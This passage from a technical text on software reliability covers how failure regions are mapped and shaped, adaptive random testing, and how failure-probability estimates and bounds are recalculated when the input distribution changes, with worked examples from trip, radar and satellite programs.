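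Finally, a report may treat tests that somebody chose by hand as if they were random. Stress tests usually make the failure probability look too high, but hand-picked tests can also make it look too low, for example if the programmer chose cases they had thought about while writing the program. There is no general way to tell the size or even the direction of the error. Using a random number generator is not enough if it draws from the wrong distribution. Uniformly random numbers fed to a radar program, for example, will hardly ever resemble a real radar signal. Testers who cannot say with what probability they drew each input have no basis for a confidence interval.

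## Finding the shape and size of failure regions

Counting failures gives an estimate of how much usage falls on failing inputs, but it doesn't show where those inputs lie. A failed test identifies only one of them. A programmer looking for the fault, a tester checking a repair, and an operator planning to run a plant differently need to know which other inputs fail along with it.

There are two ways to find the shape and size of a failure region. Testers can run the program on many inputs around a known failing input, or an analyst who has already found the fault can work out from the code which inputs it affects.

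### Scanning slices around a failing input

The trip program has only two inputs, so its failure region can be plotted directly. For a program with more inputs, testers can plot a two-dimensional slice. They start from a failing input, vary two of its values over a regular grid and keep the rest fixed. They run the program at every grid point and mark where the oracle rejects the output. A slice with 100 values per input takes 10,000 runs, whereas a full grid over 30 inputs would take 10⁶⁰.

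Paul Ammann and John Knight of the University of Virginia made slices of this kind (Knight, 1987, *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis*). They used the Launch Interceptor programs, 27 versions that students at two universities wrote separately from one specification. Each program reads a list of points on an imaginary radar track, with coordinates between −40 and 40. *An Experiment in Software Reliability* (Dunham and Lauterbach, 1988) traces the radar problem to a 1973 TRW study. NASA also used the problem in experiments that debugged the same program many times.

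Ammann and Knight show slices of the failure regions of two faults, numbered 6.2 and 6.3. The first slice comes from an input domain with 30 dimensions and has grid points 0.2 apart. The second comes from one with 18 dimensions and has grid points 0.000001 apart. In both slices, the program is wrong at every grid point inside the region's boundary. If both plots have the same number of grid points, the first slice has 4 × 10¹⁰ times the area of the second, because its grid spacing is 200,000 times as large in each direction.

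Whether a region looks solid depends on the grid spacing. The original tests of these programs used coordinates rounded to the nearest 0.1, which is 100,000 steps on the finer grid. The second region would almost certainly have appeared as an isolated point in those tests.

Ammann and Knight also measured how hard it is to get out of a failure region. Sensor readings are imprecise, so a program that has produced an unacceptable output could change its readings slightly and try again. They moved every radar point to a random place on a small circle around it, and repeated this 50 times for each failing input in a sample. They then calculated what fraction of each fault's failure probability would remain after one or more retries, assuming the program always detects a wrong output.

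| Fault | One retry, radius 0.001 | One retry, radius 0.01 | One retry, radius 0.1 | Three retries, radius 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.1, 6.3, 8.1 and 8.2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 6.2 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 7.1 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| 9.1 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.07 |

A move of 0.001, one part in 80,000 of a coordinate's range, eliminated the failures from four of the seven faults. For fault 6.2, one retry with a move of 0.1 still left 87 per cent of the failures, and three retries left 75 per cent. Three retries would have left 66 per cent if each had the same independent 0.87 chance of failing. They left more because inputs near the edge of the failure region escape easily, while those deep inside keep failing.

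Bishop (1993), in *The Variation of Software Survival Time for Different Operational Input Profiles*, examined more faults. He plotted 15 slices around a failing input for the faults in two Fortran programs written to the same specification for a reactor trip function. All 30 faults had contiguous regions, meaning that their failing inputs lay together. Bishop called the regions "blobs", though he admitted that many were angular and elongated. He also pointed out that the application was fairly simple and that many of the faults were large and had been found by developers before release. Faults that survive into use may have different failure regions.

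*Real-time software failure characterization* (Dunham and Finelli, 1990) describes NASA studies of how aerospace software fails. According to *Analytical Derivation of Software Failure Regions* (Shimeall, Bolchoz and Griffin, 1991), Dunham and Finelli scanned other software the way Ammann and Knight did and called its failure regions "error crystals". That name fits the straight edges and sharp corners in Bishop's plots better than Bishop's own term does.

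Slices can make a rare failure look common. One of Bishop's faults had a failure rate of only 10⁻⁴ under uniformly random inputs, but some of its slices showed a failure at every point because the fault depended on only one or two of the inputs.

Suppose a program has six inputs, each uniform between 0 and 1. It fails whenever the first is between 0.50 and 0.51 and the second is between 0.30 and 0.31, whatever the other four are. Its failure probability is 0.01 × 0.01, or 10⁻⁴. A slice through a failing point varies two inputs and holds the other four fixed, so there are 15 possible slices. Six of them hold both critical inputs at failing values, so every point in them fails. Eight vary one critical input and contain a failing band 0.01 wide across the slice. The remaining slice varies both critical inputs and contains a failing square with an area of 10⁻⁴. On average, 41 per cent of a slice's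 area fails, which is about 4,000 times the failure probability.

Testers place every slice through an input that fails, so the black area in a slice is not an estimate of P. The slices do help with diagnosis. If a slice is completely black, its two input variables do not affect whether the program fails, at least while the other variables keep their values. Bishop notes that the slices with the smallest failure regions tend to contain the variables that trigger the fault.

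### Searching for the boundary

Testers can use fewer test runs by searching only for the edge of a failure region. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Identification of Failure Regions for Programs with Numeric Inputs*, start from one failing input and step outwards in a chosen direction until the program gives a correct output. They then reverse direction with half the step size, and keep halving it as they approach the boundary.

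For example, the original trip program fails at x = 0.5 and y = 0.55. Increasing x by 0.08 brings the sum to 1.13, where the program trips correctly. Moving x back 0.04 produces a failure, moving it forward 0.02 produces a correct trip, and moving it back 0.01 produces a failure at x = 0.55, exactly on the boundary. Repeating the search in other directions finds more boundary points, and joining them gives an approximate outline of the failure region.

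The method assumes a single failure region that is convex, with no dents or holes. Even if this is true, the approximate region is smaller than the real one. If the real region is a circle and the testers find four evenly spaced boundary points, the square that joins them covers only 64 per cent of it. More directions improve the fit, but the number needed grows quickly with the number of inputs. One version of the method uses two directions for each input plus one diagonal for each combination of signs, which makes eight directions for two inputs and more than a billion for 30.

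Another approach is to run every input within a set distance of the failure. Ahmad and Oriol's *Evaluation of ADFD and ADFD+ techniques* did this with two automated tools on a large collection of open-source Java programs. One method, which creates a set of bits, failed for every negative integer. The first tool reported failures from −18 to −1, and the second from −512 to −1. Both reports were true, but their lower limits came from the range each tool searched. Another method ran out of memory when its input reached about 698 million. That boundary would move on a computer with a different amount of memory, because available memory is one of the unrecorded inputs that affect the result.

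If the input domain is small enough, testers can run the program on every input. van der Meulen (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, studied programs that people around the world had submitted to a programming contest website. He ran each one on a benchmark of usually 2,500 or 10,000 inputs, which for some problems covered the whole input domain. He could then list every benchmark input on which each program failed and group programs that failed on exactly the same inputs.

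### Deriving the region from the code

An analyst who knows the fault can find its failure region without running the program. Shimeall and colleagues define the region as the set of inputs for which the program reaches the faulty code, the faulty code produces a wrong internal state (such as a wrong value in a variable), and that state reaches the output.

Suppose a new version of the trip program must also trip whenever x alone exceeds 0.9. Its programmer has written separate branches for high and low values of x:

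```
1  if x > 0.5 then s := y + y
2  else s := x + y
3  trip := (s > 1) or (x > 0.9)
```

The fault is in line 1, which adds y to itself instead of to x. The program reaches the faulty assignment if x > 0.5. It gives s a wrong value if y + y differs from x + y, that is, if x ≠ y.

The wrong value changes the output only if x ≤ 0.9, since above 0.9 the program trips anyway, and only if one of y + y and x + y exceeds 1 while the other does not. When x is above 0.5, y + y cannot exceed 1 unless x + y does too. The only possible failure is therefore a missed trip, with x + y > 1 and y ≤ 0.5. The three conditions together simplify to

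0.5 < x ≤ 0.9 and 1 − x < y ≤ 0.5.

The condition x ≠ y is no longer needed, because y is now always smaller than x. The region is a triangle with an area of 0.08. Under uniform usage, the program computes a wrong value of s on half of its runs but fails on only 8 per cent of all runs. The same formula gives the failure probability for any other usage, which is one in six in the transients described earlier and 0 in steady operation.

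In a longer program, the analyst follows every path from an input statement to the fault and collects the conditions at each branch. They use the assignments along the path to rewrite those conditions in terms of the inputs. From the fault onwards, they keep a list of variables that contain wrong values. They add a variable when the program calculates it from one already on the list, and remove it when the program overwrites it with a value that does not depend on the fault.

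The analyst must also check whether the output is right despite the wrong value, because the list alone can make the region too large. In the example, trip depends on s, so the list would include trip for every input with x above 0.5 and x ≠ y, and the region would have an area of 0.5 instead of 0.08. Shimeall and colleagues also check the output in their own example, a 29-line function that decides whether a rectangle, seen from a fixed point, spans an angle of at most 90 degrees. On one branch, the function uses the wrong corner. The angle is then wrong for every rectangle with a width above zero, but the answer is wrong only if the true and calculated angles are on opposite sides of 90 degrees.

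Shimeall and colleagues prove that their conditions describe exactly the inputs that fail, assuming that the analyst has described the fault correctly, knows what every loop does and can ignore all other faults. They acknowledge that the last assumption may be quite restrictive early in testing. Because faults can interact, regions derived separately for each fault may not combine into the right failure set.

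They also found the manual method too slow and tiring for large programs and built five tools to help with it, although an analyst still has to choose paths and simplify complicated expressions. Unlike slicing, the method gives a result that covers all the inputs at once and has exact boundaries. After a repair, testers can draw new inputs from the whole region to check that the repair works everywhere, instead of repeating the one test that failed.

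### Why regions form bands and sheets

Failing inputs tend to lie together because of how programs calculate. Bishop treats a program as a chain of functions, each passing its result to the next. A fault in one function usually gives wrong results over a continuous range of that function's inputs. For example, the programmer may have put the boundary between two calculations in the wrong place or entered a wrong value in a table.

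Projecting that range back through the earlier functions gives the program inputs that fail. Suppose an earlier step adds x and y, and a later step goes wrong only when the sum is exactly 1.05. The failing inputs then form the line x + y = 1.05. If the later step goes wrong for all sums between 1 and 1.1, the line widens into a band, which is how the original trip program gets its failure region. With three inputs to the sum, the band becomes a flat slab, and with more inputs it becomes the higher-dimensional equivalent. If the earlier step multiplies x and y instead, the band is curved.

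One of Bishop's faults follows this pattern. The reactor-trip programs calculate the reactor's power from several measurements. For a fault within or after that calculation, the edges of the failure region tend to follow lines of constant power, which run at an angle to the axes of all the measurements involved.

Steps after the fault can hide some of the errors, which Bishop calls masking. If the program combines several signals and trips when any of them is on, one correct "on" signal makes a wrong "off" signal harmless. If a program limits a result to a maximum of 100, an earlier step can produce 150 instead of 120 without changing the result. Masking removes parts of the failure region, often along straight lines. In the three-line program above, the extra trip at x > 0.9 reduces the triangle's area from 0.125 to 0.08.

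Bishop concludes that a failure region's shape depends more on where the fault is in the program than on what the mistake was. An engineer could therefore predict the likely shape by putting an artificial fault in the same place and mapping its region.

The argument does not guarantee one solid region for each fault. If an earlier step squares x, and a later one fails when the square is between 0.25 and 0.36, there are two separate regions, from 0.5 to 0.6 and from −0.6 to −0.5. If an earlier step takes the remainder after dividing a whole number by 1,000, and a later one fails when the remainder is 7, every thousandth input fails, so no two failing inputs are neighbours. Bishop's theory suits numerical control programs because they contain many smooth calculations. It predicts much less about programs that scramble their inputs or look them up in tables.

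### Spreading tests to find a region sooner

If failing inputs cluster together, so do inputs on which the program works. An input close to a test that passed will then probably pass too, so testers looking for a first failure should try inputs farther away. Adaptive random testing applies this idea by spreading random tests more evenly over the input domain.

Chen, Leung and Mak (2004), in *Adaptive Random Testing*, sort failure patterns into three types. In a block pattern, the failing inputs form one or a few compact regions. In a strip pattern, they form a long, narrow band. In a point pattern, they are isolated or form tiny regions scattered over the whole domain. Their example of a strip is a program that tests whether x + y > 3 when it should test whether x + y > 4. With x and y between 0 and 10, the program fails on a band that covers 3.5 per cent of the domain. *Toward Cost-effective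 Adaptive Random Testing* (2023) fits other shapes into the same three types, counting a circle as a block and a narrow ellipse as a strip.

In the standard version of the method, the tester begins with one random input. Before each later test, the computer draws ten random candidates and measures the distance from each to the nearest input already tested. The tester runs the candidate with the greatest distance, and these steps repeat until a test fails.

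Chen, Leung and Mak compared adaptive random testing with ordinary random testing on 12 published numerical programs into which they had put faults. They repeated each comparison 3,000 times and counted the tests needed to produce the first failure. Adaptive testing reduced the average number in every program, by between 1 and 52 per cent, and by at least 34 per cent in nine of them. The largest reduction was from 1,431 tests to 686. The smallest, from 636 to 629, could be due to chance.

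No other way of spreading the tests could do much better. *Adaptive Random Testing*, a later review by Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2009), describes a proof that even a tester who knows a region's size, shape and orientation, but not its location, can at best halve the expected number of tests. If the region covers one thousandth of the domain, random testing needs 1,000 tests on average to hit it. The ideal alternative is a grid of 1,000 points spaced so that exactly one falls in the region, wherever it is. The tester doesn't know which one, so reaching it takes about 500 tests on average. The limit is an average over all possible locations, and the result for a particular program can be slightly better.

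Comparing methods by the number of tests they need ignores the time spent choosing those tests. Arcuri and Briand (2011), in *Adaptive random testing*, ran nearly ten trillion tests on 3,727 programs with artificial faults and concluded that adaptive random testing is probably impractical in most situations because calculating distances takes too long. On a program that classifies triangles, ordinary random testing found failures within milliseconds, while adaptive testing took prohibitively long. They also objected that earlier studies had relied on simulations or on programs with unrealistically high failure rates.

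The number of distance calculations grows with the square of the number of tests. With ten candidates each time, n tests take about 5n² calculations. If the method halves the number of tests from 1,000 to 500, it does about 2,500 distance calculations for each test saved, which may be worthwhile if a test takes several seconds. If it halves the number from a million to 500,000, it does about 2.5 million calculations for each test saved. The method is therefore least practical for very reliable programs, where failures are hardest to find.

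Meyer (2011), in *Testing insights*, replied to Arcuri and Briand that he would not believe any conclusions about testing drawn from artificial faults until he saw evidence to justify them. His own group tests real software containing its programmers' own mistakes. His objection also applies to the gains that Chen, Leung and Mak reported, since they used artificial faults, but not to the arithmetic about distances. Biagiola, Feldt and Tonella (2024), in *Adaptive Random Testing with Q-grams*, propose a version of the method based on short sequences of symbols to address the time spent computing distances.

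The evidence that real failure regions are contiguous is also thinner than much of this work suggests. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2020), which reviewed 140 papers, explains that researchers running simulations choose a failure pattern and a failure rate, then place an artificial region of that kind at random in the input domain. These simulations can show how well adaptive random testing performs if failures form blocks, but not whether real failures do. *Invariant-Driven Automated Testing* (2026) calls it proven that faults occur in contiguous regions, but the direct evidence comes mostly from small numerical programs.

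Ahmad and Oriol surveyed Java code by testing 4,000 classes, the units into which Java programmers divide their code, and mapped failures in 57. They classified 50 of these as strips, two as points, one as a block and four as mixtures. But they based the labels only on the number of neighbouring failures, calling up to five a point, six to 49 a block, and 50 or more a strip. In 47 of the 57 cases the input was a single number, so the region could not have been a strip in the usual sense. Their tool also favoured extreme values when looking for the first failure, and long runs of failing inputs are likely among such values. The survey does support the view that failing inputs often have failing neighbours, at least for code that takes numbers.

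For other kinds of input, testers have to decide what counts as a neighbour. Chen, Kuo and colleagues suggest listing the features that affect a program's behaviour and counting how many of them differ between two inputs. For a program that recognises objects, these could be colour, shape and size, so a small red cube and a small red sphere would differ in one feature. This works only if inputs with similar features lead to similar calculations. Otherwise, adaptive testing is no more effective than random testing and takes longer.

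### When shape affects reliability

If each input is drawn independently from the usage distribution, a failure region affects reliability only through its mass, the total usage probability of the inputs in it. Its shape has no effect because Nelson's formula does not depend on which inputs are neighbours. A solid block that receives 1 per cent of usage and a million scattered points that together receive 1 per cent give the same failure probability and the same chance of completing any given number of runs without a failure.

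The number of inputs in the region doesn't matter either, although work on adaptive random testing generally defines the failure rate as the share of all possible inputs that fail. Adaptive random tests also aren't independent or drawn according to usage, so their results don't belong in the estimates and confidence limits described earlier.

The shape of a failure region affects how quickly evenly spread tests find a failure and whether a retry with slightly different data succeeds. Shape also matters when each input resembles the one before, as readings from a plant do. Bishop found in simulations that the time between failures then depends partly on the region's surface area.

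The shape of a failure region also matters when usage changes. In steady operation, with both measurements uniform between 0 and 0.5, the original trip program never fails. If both ranges move up by 0.05, the corner of the usage square enters the failure band, and the failure probability rises from 0 to 0.02. If the same share of failing inputs were scattered evenly over the whole domain, the failure probability would be 0.095 both before and after the move.

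## Recalculating the figure for a different input distribution

A failure probability is calculated for one usage distribution, and usage changes. For example, operators may run a plant closer to its limits, or a second site may install the same program under different conditions. The failure set stays the same, but it contains a different share of the inputs the program receives.

The trip program's failure probability was 0.0028 when transients made up 1 per cent of usage. If their share rises to 10 per cent, the failure probability rises to 0.028, even though the code is unchanged.

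That calculation is easy because we know the failure set. Engineers usually have only a test record or an old reliability figure. How much they can infer about reliability under the new input distribution depends on how much of the record they kept.

### How far real failure rates move

Measuring the effect of a change in usage requires the failure rate of each fault under both distributions. Ordinary testing doesn't provide these rates, because testers repair a fault after seeing it once. Boeing Computer Services solved the problem for NASA in two experiments by repeating the whole debugging process many times. *Software Reliability: Repetitive Run Experimentation and Modeling* (Nagel and Skrivan, 1982) reports the first experiment, and *Software Reliability: Additional Investigations into Modeling with Replicated Experiments* (Nagel, Scholz and Skrivan, 1984) reports the second. Each experiment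 used six newly written programs.

The programmers worked from specifications that an older, well-used program already met, and the older program served as the oracle. A computer drew random inputs from a stated usage distribution until the new program failed. The experimenters recorded which fault was responsible and how many inputs it had taken to appear, then corrected the fault and continued. They stopped when they reached a limit on the number of inputs or met a fault that would take too much work to repair. Then they put all the faults back and began another round with fresh random inputs. In the second experiment, each program went through 50 rounds. A fault's failure rate is the number of rounds in which it appeared, divided by the total number of inputs the program handled while the fault was present.

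The rates differed by a factor of around 100,000 in one program, where the most frequent fault caused a failure on 47 per cent of inputs and the rarest on about four in a million. The lower figure is rough because that fault appeared only once in 50 rounds. Many reliability growth models of the time assumed that all faults in a program were equally likely to cause a failure, and Nagel and Skrivan concluded that their data invalidated those models. Dunham and Lauterbach also rejected the assumption after 100 rounds with the radar programs.

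For two satellite-geometry programs, A3 and B3, the second experiment changed only the input distribution. Each program takes three points on the Earth's surface and an angle as input. In the first experiment the points were distributed uniformly over the sphere, and in the second their latitudes were concentrated around the equator. The table shows some of the 17 faults.

| Program and fault | What went wrong | Failure rate, uniform | Failure rate, equatorial |
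|---|---|---|---|
| A3, fault 1 | Sign of a compass direction missing | 0.237 | 0.250 |
| A3, fault 5 | Number outside the range of an inverse sine or cosine | 0.0103 | Did not occur |
| A3, fault 6 | Wrong sign for a direction of exactly 180 degrees | 0.0116 | 0.0032 |
| A3, fault 9 | Division by zero | 0.0002 | 0.0011 |
| B3, fault 1 | Wrong sign for a compass direction | 0.329 | 0.385 |
| B3, fault 2 | Variables used before they had a value | 0.081 | 0.013 |
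| B3, fault 5 | Wrong direction for paths over a pole | 0.0046 | 0.0047 |

Ten of the 17 rates changed by less than a quarter. Others changed several-fold, and fault 5 in A3 no longer turned up, although at its old rate it should have appeared in dozens of the 50 rounds. Nagel, Scholz and Skrivan print a rate of 0.000156 for it, but that is just one divided by the 6,425 inputs the program handled.

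The figures for whole programs were steadier. Before any repairs, A3's failure probability was 0.249 under uniform usage and 0.267 under equatorial usage, and for B3 the figures were 0.365 and 0.394. Nagel, Scholz and Skrivan explain that the differences between individual faults average out. In the unrepaired programs, however, most of the stability comes from a single fault that causes nearly all the failures and is insensitive to latitude. After one repair, B3's failure probability was 0.104 under uniform usage but only 0.020 under equatorial usage. After five repairs, equatorial usage had the higher figure, 0.0022 compared with 0.0012. At all the other stages, in both programs, the two figures were within a factor of two.

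### Reweighting logged tests

Testers who have logged every input and its result can reuse the log. They multiply each result by the input's density ratio, which is its probability under the new usage divided by its probability under the distribution that produced the tests. If w(k) is the density ratio of the kth test and y(k) is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, the new estimate is

P′ ≈ [w(1)y(1) + w(2)y(2) + … + w(n)y(n)]/n.

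Suppose the trip program's log contains 1,000 inputs drawn when transients were 1 per cent of usage, and transients are now 10 per cent. Inputs that only transients produce get a weight of 10, and inputs that only steady operation produces get a weight of 0.9/0.99, or 0.91. Both kinds of usage produce inputs where both measurements are between 0.4 and 0.5, and these get a weight of 1.16. The log will contain about three failures, each with a weight of 10, so the estimate will be about 0.03, compared with a true value of 0.028.

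If testers know the density ratios only up to a constant factor, they can divide by the sum of the weights instead of by n, as *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018) describes. If they have a failure rate for each stratum, they only need to change the usage shares.

A reweighted test log gives a less precise estimate than the same number of tests drawn directly from the new distribution. *Effective Sample Size for Importance Sampling based on discrepancy measures* (2016) defines the effective sample size as the number of direct draws that would give an equally precise estimate. People usually calculate it from the weights alone, as (Σw)²/Σw². According to *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020), the result always lies between 1 and n, the number of tests in the log, and a low value is a warning that the sample may be too small.

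A high effective sample size is weak evidence that an estimated failure probability is precise, because the usual formula doesn't account for which inputs failed. For the 1,000 trip tests, the formula gives about 580. But every failure in the log has a weight of 10, so the estimate has a standard error of 0.017, the same as from only 97 direct draws. Testers should therefore calculate the standard error from the weighted failures.

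The formula also does not account for inputs that the sample missed. With only 100 tests from the old usage, there is a 37 per cent chance that none comes from a transient. All the weights would then be nearly equal, the effective sample size would exceed 99, and the estimated failure probability would be 0. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (2015) warns more generally against using the variance observed in a sample to decide whether that sample is large enough.

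It also proves that, under a condition that often holds in practice, the sample size needed is roughly e^D, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the density ratio under the new distribution. When inputs are independent, their divergences add, so each input that changes multiplies the sample size. For a program with 30 independent, normally distributed readings, moving each mean by half a standard deviation gives a D of 3.75 and a sample size of about 43 tests. Moving each mean by a whole standard deviation gives a D of 15 and a sample size of about 3.3 million. Reweighting therefore works best when only a few inputs change, or when a few strata describe the change.

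The weights themselves may be wrong. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019), which covers methods for applying a classifier to new kinds of data, describes estimating the old and new distributions separately, for example by fitting normal curves, and then dividing the new by the old. Where the old probability is tiny, a small error in it can change the ratio greatly, and these inputs have the largest weights.

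Reweighting also assumes that an input that failed in testing would still fail in use. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) gives an example in which the correct labels differ between the old and new data. The classifier trained on reweighted data is wrong on nearly all the new cases, while the one trained without weights is almost always right. The same problem arises for a program when an unrecorded factor, such as the contents of memory, changes along with the usage.

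### Bounds from the old figure alone

Often the engineers no longer have the log, only the old failure probability. If they can describe both input distributions, they can still calculate an upper bound on the new failure probability in two ways.

One way to bound the new figure is to multiply the old one by the largest density ratio of any input, M. If no input has become more than M times as probable, no set of inputs has either, including the failure set, so P′ ≤ M × P. *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* (2018) uses the same step to prove that when the density ratio is bounded, a classifier's error grows by at most a factor equal to the bound. For the trip program, M is 10 and the bound is 0.028, which equals the true value because all the failing inputs have the largest ratio.

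The other is to add the total variation distance, the amount of probability that has moved from some inputs to others. It is half the sum of the absolute changes:

P′ ≤ P + ½ Σ |p′(i) − p(i)|.

In the worst case, every input whose probability rises is a failing input and none whose probability falls is. In the trip example, nine percentage points of usage move from steady operation to transients. The two kinds of usage share some inputs, so the distance between the old and new distributions is slightly smaller, 0.0864, and the new failure probability is at most 0.0028 + 0.0864, or about 0.089. An engineer who knows only the usage shares would have to use 0.09 as the distance, which gives a bound of 0.093.

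The ratio gives the better bound here, but it can be useless when a very rare kind of input becomes more common. Suppose the old failure probability is 0.001 and one kind of input rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100. The largest ratio is 1,000, so multiplying the old failure probability by it gives a bound of 1, while adding the distance to the old failure probability gives about 0.011.

Neither method lowers the figure much when a change in usage makes the program safer. If transients fall from 10 per cent of usage to 1 per cent, the trip program's failure probability falls from 0.028 to 0.0028. Steady inputs become slightly more common, so the largest density ratio is 1.1 and the bound is 0.031. The old figure does not show which inputs caused the failures, so the bound must allow for the possibility that they were in steady operation.

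*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) recommends the half-sum for monitoring AI systems that act in the physical world, but notes that it measures change rather than risk. If the program does equally well on the inputs that gained and lost usage, its overall success rate stays the same. In an example with four kinds of scenario, success rates range from 0.86 to 0.98, and a shift in usage lowers the overall rate from 0.962 to 0.9425. When the rate for each kind of scenario is known, multiplying the half-sum by the gap between the best and worst rates, here 0.12, gives a much tighter limit on the change in the overall rate. The drop of 0.0195 therefore means that at least 16 per cent of usage must have moved.

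NASA's latitude data seem to conflict with the ratio bound. If the first experiment's points were uniform over the sphere by area, the density ratio lies between 0.81 and 1.27 for one latitude and between 0.53 and 2.06 for three independent points. No fault's failure rate should then have fallen by more than 47 per cent. Yet the rate for fault 2 in B3 fell by 84 per cent, and the fault appeared in 44 of the 50 rounds, too many for chance to explain the drop. Perhaps the first experiment made all latitudes equally likely, which would have put far more points near the poles. Or something besides the inputs may have changed. Fault 2 used uninitialized variables, so its effect could depend on what memory contained.

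### Inputs that the tests never reached

If the new usage includes inputs that had no chance of being tested, their density ratio is infinite and there are no test results for them to reweight. For example, if testers tried the trip program only in steady operation, a program that fails on every input outside steady operation would have produced the same test record, so no method can give a bound below 1 for those inputs without further assumptions. If they make up 5 per cent of the new usage, the bound for the whole program cannot be below 0.05, however many tests it passed.

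Jones (2020), in a mailing-list discussion titled *What do we know about software reliability?*, cites the first Ariane 5 rocket as an example. It was lost in 1996 while running guidance software from Ariane 4, in flight conditions that Jones says were outside the earlier analysis. Jones adds that data on the environments where software runs are very hard to obtain, so engineers may not know they have left the tested range.

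The extra assumptions have to come from outside the test results. An analyst may be able to show from the code that the program runs the same calculations on the new inputs as on the old ones, or experts may judge that the new conditions are no harder on the program than the old ones.

### Scaling by how often the code runs

Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, describes usage by how often it executes each part of the program. The method starts from a bound for unchanged usage. Suppose a fault causes a failure with probability λ per test and programmers repair it as soon as it does. By the same formula as for operational testing, the chance of a failure on the next run after T tests is

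λ(1 − λ)^T.

If λ is large, the tests will almost certainly have found the fault, and if λ is tiny, the fault will rarely cause a failure. The expression is largest at λ = 1/(T + 1), where it is just under 1/(eT). For N faults, the chance of a failure on the next run is therefore less than N/(eT). With 10 faults and 10,000 tests, this bound is about 0.00037.

The bound requires an estimate of N and assumes that repairs are perfect. It is a prediction, though it is easy to mistake for a confidence limit. In a message that Jones quotes, Bishop explains that it concerns some future time, assumes programmers will be repairing faults until then, and doesn't require the tests to be free of failures.

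To apply the bound to new usage, Bishop divides the program into segments, stretches of code that always run from beginning to end. He assumes that each fault lies in one segment, that every line is equally likely to contain a fault, and that a fault's failure rate is proportional to how often its segment runs. The bound then changes by a factor of

S = Σ [L(j)/L] × [q′(j)/q(j)],

where L(j)/L is segment j's share of the program's lines, and q(j) and q′(j) are the number of times it runs per execution of the program in testing and in use.

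In Bishop's example, a program has an opening segment and two alternative branches, each ten lines long. Testing sends 99 per cent of inputs down one branch, but users send half down each.

| Segment | Executions per run in testing | Executions per run in use | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Branch 1 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.505 |
| Branch 2 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 50 |

The segments are equally long, so S is the plain average of the three ratios, which is 17.2. With 10 faults and 10,000 tests, the bound rises from 0.00037 to 0.0063. Almost all of the increase comes from the neglected branch.

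If testing is split 50:50 and usage 99:1, the ratios are 1, 1.98 and 0.02, and S is exactly 1. Bishop calls a test distribution "fair" if it exercises alternative branches in proportion to their length, because the bound then stays the same however users divide their inputs between the branches. This is rarely possible in real programs, because loops can run more often in use than in testing, and one decision can constrain another. For example, a test that makes a > 20 true 90 per cent of the time cannot make a > 10 true only half the time.

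Testers can still get closer to fairness by testing under-tested segments directly. If 1,000 tests of the whole program execute branch 2 only 10 times, 490 direct tests of that branch reduce S from 17.2 to 0.84. Bishop assumes that any fault in code that no test has executed causes a failure every time that code runs.

The weak point is the assumption that failures are proportional to executions. The original trip program compares x + y with the mistyped constant on every run, so the comparison's execution rate is always 1, and so is S. But the program's failure probability rises tenfold when transients go from 1 to 10 per cent of usage. After 1,000 tests under the old usage, the supposed bound, N/(eT), is 0.00037 for one fault. The chance that the fault survives those tests and then causes a failure under the new usage is 0.0017, nearly five times as high.

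The assumption does better with the three-line version of the program, whose faulty line runs only when x exceeds 0.5, but it gets only the direction of the change right, not the size. When usage changes from uniform to transient, the line's execution rate rises by a third, from 0.5 to 0.67, while the failure probability roughly doubles, from 0.08 to 0.167.

Bishop acknowledges that failures can become more common even when execution rates stay the same. He tested the method on two real programs. One was a reactor-trip program with 12 known faults. When he drew its inputs from normal distributions, which favour middle values, six of the 140 executable segments never ran. Switching from those tests to uniform usage multiplied the bound by 115, compared with 0.9 for the reverse switch. Bishop measured each fault's failure rate under both distributions and calculated the average failure probability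 after any number of tests under one distribution and a switch to the other. The results stayed within the rescaled bounds for this program and for a European Space Agency program with 28 known faults.

This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from two programs and from totals over many faults, which may hide a single fault that behaves like the mistyped constant. Bishop advises against replacing realistic tests with nearly fair ones. His method is more convincing as a guide to which code needs more testing than as a source of a figure for a safety case.

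### A confidence bound when no test has failed

When no test has failed, reweighting gives an estimate of 0 whatever the new input distribution is. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2017) gives an upper limit on the probability of failure for such cases, without requiring an estimate of the number of faults.

They divide the demands on a protection system into strata, such as different kinds of plant incident. Stratum j has received n(j) tests, has an unknown failure probability q(j), and will make up a share p(j) of the new usage. At 95 per cent confidence, they rule out any combination of failure probabilities that would have passed all the tests less than 5 per cent of the time. Every remaining combination satisfies

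n(1)q(1) + n(2)q(2) + … ≤ ln 20 ≈ 3.

The worst case within this limit puts all the failures in the stratum with the most usage per test. The upper limit on the failure probability is therefore

3 × the largest value of p(j)/n(j).

If the tests match the usage, the formula reduces to 3/n. Otherwise, the limit is larger by a factor equal to the largest density ratio of any stratum. This is the earlier ratio bound applied to a confidence limit.

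Suppose a corrected trip program passes 990 steady tests and 10 transient ones. The upper limit on its failure probability is 0.003 if transients make up 1 per cent of usage, and 0.03 if they make up 10 per cent. If it had passed 900 steady tests and 100 transient ones instead, the limits would have been 0.0033 and 0.003. Replacing 90 of the steady tests with transient ones would therefore have raised the limit slightly under the old usage and cut it by a factor of ten under the new one.

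Bishop and Povyakalo recommend running extra tests to guard against a change in usage. In their example, a system passes 3,000 tests in five strata, the smallest of which has only six tests, and the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its probability of failure is 0.001. If the smallest stratum's share of usage rises from 0.2 to 10.2 per cent, the formula gives a new limit of 0.051. An exact calculation gives 0.040, so the formula is conservative. With 300 extra tests in the smallest stratum, the limit stays below 0.0023 even if any one stratum's share rises by ten percentage points. With 300 extra tests in each of the five strata, it stays at 0.001.

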